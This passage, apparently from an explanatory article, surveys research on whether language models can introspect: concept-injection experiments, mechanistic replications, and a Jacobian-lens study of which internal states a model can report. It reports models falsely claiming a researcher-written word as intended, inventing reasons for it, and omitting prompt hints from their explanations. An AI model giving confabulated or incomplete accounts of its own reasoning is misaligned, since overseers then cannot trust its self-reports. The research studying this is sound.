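The prompt's explanation of what to look for also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had recognised the concept. Users are unlikely to describe a possible fault to a model in advance, so the 20 percent detection rate with the explanatory prompt probably overstates how often a model would report one unprompted.

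### Intended and unintended words

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers give the model a sentence and ask for the first word that comes to mind, but they write the reply themselves, using an unrelated word such as "bread". They then ask the model whether it meant to give that reply, rather than asking about injected thoughts. It usually answers that the word was an accident.

The model could reach this conclusion by rereading the conversation, since "bread" doesn't fit. To test whether it also uses its earlier activations, Lindsey injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, before "bread" appeared as its reply. Opus 4.1 then claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread". Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting the concept of bread after the reply.

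So the model's answer depended partly on what its activations represented before the word appeared, but it was false, because the researchers had chosen the word in both cases. The model also invented reasons why bread had come to mind, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave reasons for choosing between identical stockings. A self-report can therefore depend on a real internal state and still be false.

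The most effective layer in this experiment was slightly over halfway through the network, and the layer that worked best for injected thoughts had no effect. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms, so a model that is good at one may be bad at the other.

### Does injection just make the model say yes?

Injecting a concept might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, perhaps by making it less sure of its usual answer. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions to which it normally says "no", and it didn't say "yes" more often. The model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it talk about the concept. When the prompt let it talk about any concept after answering "no", it still detected 18 percent of injections in 50 trials.

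In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and looked for the mechanism. Lindsey is a co-author, so the replication isn't fully independent. They injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B. The model detected 66.1 percent of injections for the 242 easier concepts and 8.8 percent for the 258 harder ones, with no false alarms. These rates count any report of an injected thought, even if the model names the wrong concept.

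If the model were only being pushed toward "yes", a single direction in its activations should be responsible. Macar and colleagues found the direction that best separated the average easy concept from the average hard one. They then gave each easy concept a hard concept's value along this direction and left the rest unchanged. Detection fell from 66.1 to 39.0 percent, but it should have fallen to 8.8 percent if nothing else mattered. When they instead kept that value and replaced everything else, detection fell to 44.4 percent.

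They also tested opposite pushes. If $d$ is the direction that leads to "yes", then for any two concepts $A$ and $B$,

$$(A-B)\cdot d = -(B-A)\cdot d,$$

so if adding $A-B$ makes "yes" more likely, adding $B-A$ should make it less likely. Yet for 23.3 percent of pairs of easy concepts, the model reported a thought in both cases. A bias toward "yes" may explain part of the detection rate, but it can't explain all of it.

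Macar and colleagues traced detection to two groups of features. "Gate" features make the model answer "no" by default. "Evidence carrier" features, in the layers just after the injection, respond to unusual activations and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these suppress a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends on mostly separate mechanisms in later layers.

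Models seem to acquire this ability after their initial training on text. With only that initial training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. Researchers can examine copies of OLMo, another open model, saved at several stages of training. OLMo began to tell the two cases apart only after training on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Training on just the preferred replies didn't produce the ability, nor did training on pairs with the preferred and rejected labels shuffled.

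Later training teaches chatbots to deny having thoughts, which may also hide some of what a model can detect. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests. With a weaker injection than before, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. Low detection rates may therefore be partly due to models not reporting changes they detect.

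### Noticing without knowing what

Even when models detect an injection, they often name the wrong concept. Before Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction, Gemma detected 10.8 percent of the weaker injections but both detected and correctly named only 4.6 percent. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could also detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple", and they needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to guess the right concept.

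This suggests that detection works more like a warning light than like reading one's own thoughts. The evidence carriers might respond to anything that doesn't fit the context, not only to injections. Singh and colleagues found that models often report altered activations when only the prompt is odd.

Small models can do better with training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that learned to report injected concepts, including ones that weren't in its training examples, such as "volcano". But Singh and colleagues excluded models trained this way from their own tests, because the training might give a model a special mechanism for this one task. A trained detector could still be useful to developers, but its success would be weak evidence of what other models can do.

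### Which internal states a model can report

Concept injection doesn't show how much of a model's normal activity it could report. In July 2026 Anthropic published a study of that question, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues. They count a representation as reportable if it tends to make the model say a particular word, now or later, across many different texts. They measure this with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, it computes

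$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

which is the average effect that a small change in the activations at position $t$ has on the final layer's activations at the same or a later position $t'$. The average covers a thousand texts. Multiplying the result by the model's last weights gives, for every word in the vocabulary, the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say it.

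The averaging makes this a test of reportability. In a single text, an activation might lead to a word for reasons specific to that text, but if a direction has the same effect in many texts, the model can generally put it into words. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually up to 25.

One experiment tested whether the J-space controls what Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports by asking the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. Replacing the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby".

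This test alone is somewhat circular, since the lens looks for directions that affect words. So Gurnee and colleagues also took representations of concepts found without the lens, in the way Lindsey had, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They repeated the swaps with each part, scaled to the same size, and counted how often the new item became one of the model's five likeliest answers:

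| What they swapped | Share of the concept's variance | New item in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | not applicable | 88% |
| The part inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | about 93% | 5% |

The outside part's effect fell to zero when they also stopped it from affecting the J-space in later layers. Results were similar for injected thoughts, where the model named the concept nearly as often with the inside part as with the lens directions, but rarely with the outside part. This version measured which word the model used to name the thought, so it tests naming more than noticing. Turning off the 1 percent of attention heads that mainly carry J-space content between words cut the naming rate from 54 to 9 percent.

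Most of the model's activity lies outside the J-space, which never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. Some of this outside activity affects the output, but the model can't report it. For example, Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at about the right width when it continues a text, which requires some record of how many characters each line has. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this, and changing the directions for numbers didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space. The model answered 46, and after the researchers replaced the forties with the sixties there, it answered 65.

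The 10 percent figure is only a rough guide to how much a model could report. Variance measures the size of activations, not their importance, and the small inside part had most of the effect in the swaps. The lens also covers only concepts whose name is a single token, so it splits "prompt injection" into two concepts. Its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. A better tool might find more reportable activity.

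The study's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's study changed partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

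### Noticing a disturbance and explaining an answer

Injections never happen in ordinary use. When a model follows a hint in a prompt or makes an arithmetic mistake, it is computing normally, so a mechanism that responds to unusual activations may not be triggered. The ability to detect injections therefore gives little reason to expect models to mention the hints that they often leave out of their explanations.

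Even when a model's report was successful, Lindsey could verify only that there was an injection and what it represented. The experiment could not show whether the model was right when it added that the thought felt "overly intense" or stood out unnaturally.

The swaps by Gurnee and colleagues come closer to the computation behind an answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 must first work out that the animal is a spider. The lens showed "spider", though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time. So some of a model's steps toward an answer are in a form it could report. A report of "spider" would still leave out how the model got from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight.

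A correct report made afterwards may not describe the earlier computation either. If someone asked Sonnet 4.5 why it had broken a line at a certain point, it might correctly reply that the line had 46 characters. But the model may not have had that number in a form it could report until it was asked.

A stricter test would replace "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state while it answers, stop interfering, and then ask which animal's legs it had counted. Someone who saw only the text would probably guess that the model had thought of a spider and miscounted. If the model regularly answered "ant", and named other animals when researchers swapped those in, it would be reporting a step that had determined its answer.
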